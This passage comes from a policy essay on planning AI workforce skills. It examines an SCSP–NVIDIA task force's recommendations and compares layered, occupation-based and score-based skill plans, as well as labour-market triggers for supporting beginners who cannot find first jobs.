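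NVIDIA has an interest in these conclusions. According to SCSP, when the task force began, Ned Finkle, an NVIDIA vice-president, presented it as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI by investing in people. But several of its 19 recommendations, including subsidised accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses, would also increase AI use and therefore demand for NVIDIA's chips. The finding that the causes are contested suits the company better than one that blames AI, but it is a fair description of the evidence.

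Better data could narrow the dispute. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study of job advertisements by Chen and colleagues, which found falling demand for workers in jobs that AI tends to automate and rising demand in jobs where people work with it. Both changes would be expected if AI were a cause, but the result does not separate beginners from experienced staff. A labour ministry could compare junior and senior hiring within the same companies before and after each adopted coding agents. If interest rates were the cause, companies that had not adopted agents should have cut junior hiring just as much.

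Layered plans do not cause the loss of first jobs, and they can pay for people to move between layers. AI Singapore's apprenticeship, for example, pays a former civil engineer to spend nine months on a real project. The task force wants colleges to require paid work placements and assess students partly on portfolios of their work. Placements would give students some of the experience graduates used to get in a first job. But they depend on employers who have become reluctant to hire beginners, so a government may have to pay part of the wage.

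Japan, Singapore, Indonesia and South Korea have set targets that reveal little about movement between layers. Japan, for instance, counts graduates at each level but not how many of its AI-literate workers later become system builders. A government worried about the layers becoming ranks could publish that number every year, which would at least show whether fewer people are making that move.

### People outside the three layers

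Some people who matter a great deal to a country's use of AI, most clearly managers, belong to none of the layers. The US Defense Department gave its leaders their own category. Coding agents add to managers' work. Someone at the hospital has to decide whether nurses may connect home-made tools to patient records, and a manager who has never thought about access may approve the first tool and only later find out about the other 39.

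An inspector from a health regulator neither builds nor uses the summary tool, but she has to know which test results to ask for and how to judge their quality. She might do this at 30 hospitals a year. A literacy course is too shallow for this work, while an engineering degree is more than she needs and would qualify her for a job that probably pays better.

AI models depend on data-centre technicians, who keep the power, cooling and networks running and whose knowledge is mostly electrical or mechanical. A planner who looked only at AI vacancies would miss a shortage of electricians, because it would appear in the statistics as delayed construction. The data centres Canada hopes to build will need many people with these skills, which courses on writing chatbot prompts will not teach.

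The layers also leave out people affected by other people's use of AI. When Michigan's software wrongly flagged people for fraud, they needed to know that the accusation was automated and how to appeal it, not how to operate the software. The same is true of a patient if an error in an AI-written summary affects her treatment.

A single extra layer for everyone left over would not help much, because an electrician and a hospital inspector need different training. A government could instead name each group in the plan and give it its own headcount and budget.

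### Occupations, scores and triggers

Taken further, this becomes a plan by occupation, in which the ministry lists what a nurse, an inspector or an electrician has to be able to do with AI, instead of asking how many people belong to the applied layer. The nurse's list would include checking a summary against the chart, and the electrician's might contain very little about AI. Singapore's accountancy course already works this way within a layered strategy.

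If a specialist spent 20 hours a year on each of the more than 800 occupations in the official US classification, the work would take around 16,000 hours, or ten full-time jobs, which is a small staff for a national programme. A harder problem is that the lists can go out of date unnoticed. If the task force is right that tasks change before occupations do, a nurse's job title will stay the same while half of her list becomes obsolete. The ministry would also still need totals for small groups, such as AI engineers, who are spread across almost every industry.

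Another alternative is to score everyone on one continuous scale. This avoids arguments about which layer the tool-building nurse belongs in, and it can reflect small improvements. But a single score hides what people are good at. Suppose a nurse scores 90 out of 100 for spotting errors in summaries and 20 for building software, while an engineer scores 20 and 90. Both average 55, but the hospital could not safely swap them. A separate score for each skill would solve this, but it would require better tests. Existing tests of AI literacy are not good enough to decide who gets a job.

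Some American policy organisations start from what happens to workers rather than from what workers know. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI will affect jobs unevenly, so policy should be targeted and adaptable. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* sorts policies rather than people, grouping them into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. The SCSP–NVIDIA task force wants governments to set thresholds in advance and start or expand support when labour-market data cross them.

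Triggers are attractive because the government can act without first settling whether AI is to blame. A junior programmer who cannot find work needs the same help whether the cause is coding agents or high interest rates. A threshold also keeps the government from paying for a crisis that never comes. But the trigger has to measure the right thing. If employers stop hiring beginners and keep everyone else, a trigger based on layoffs would never go off, and one based on total employment could miss beginners whose places went to experienced staff. It would have to track first-time hiring by occupation. The task force itself says that the United States lacks good real-time data, and recommends that the Bureau of Labor Statistics run a partnership to combine records from companies, states and colleges.

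Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about job losses is no excuse for failing to enact policies that would help workers today. Even if a trigger works, the delay can be long. Suppose support for beginners starts once hiring has been 20% below normal for two quarters, and the figures take two months to appear. Someone who left college in June and found nothing would get help at the end of February. A permanent scheme that pays part of a beginner's wage could start in July, with a trigger used to set the number of funded places. Under either approach, a ministry would still need a list of skills to teach beginners, whether by layer or by occupation.
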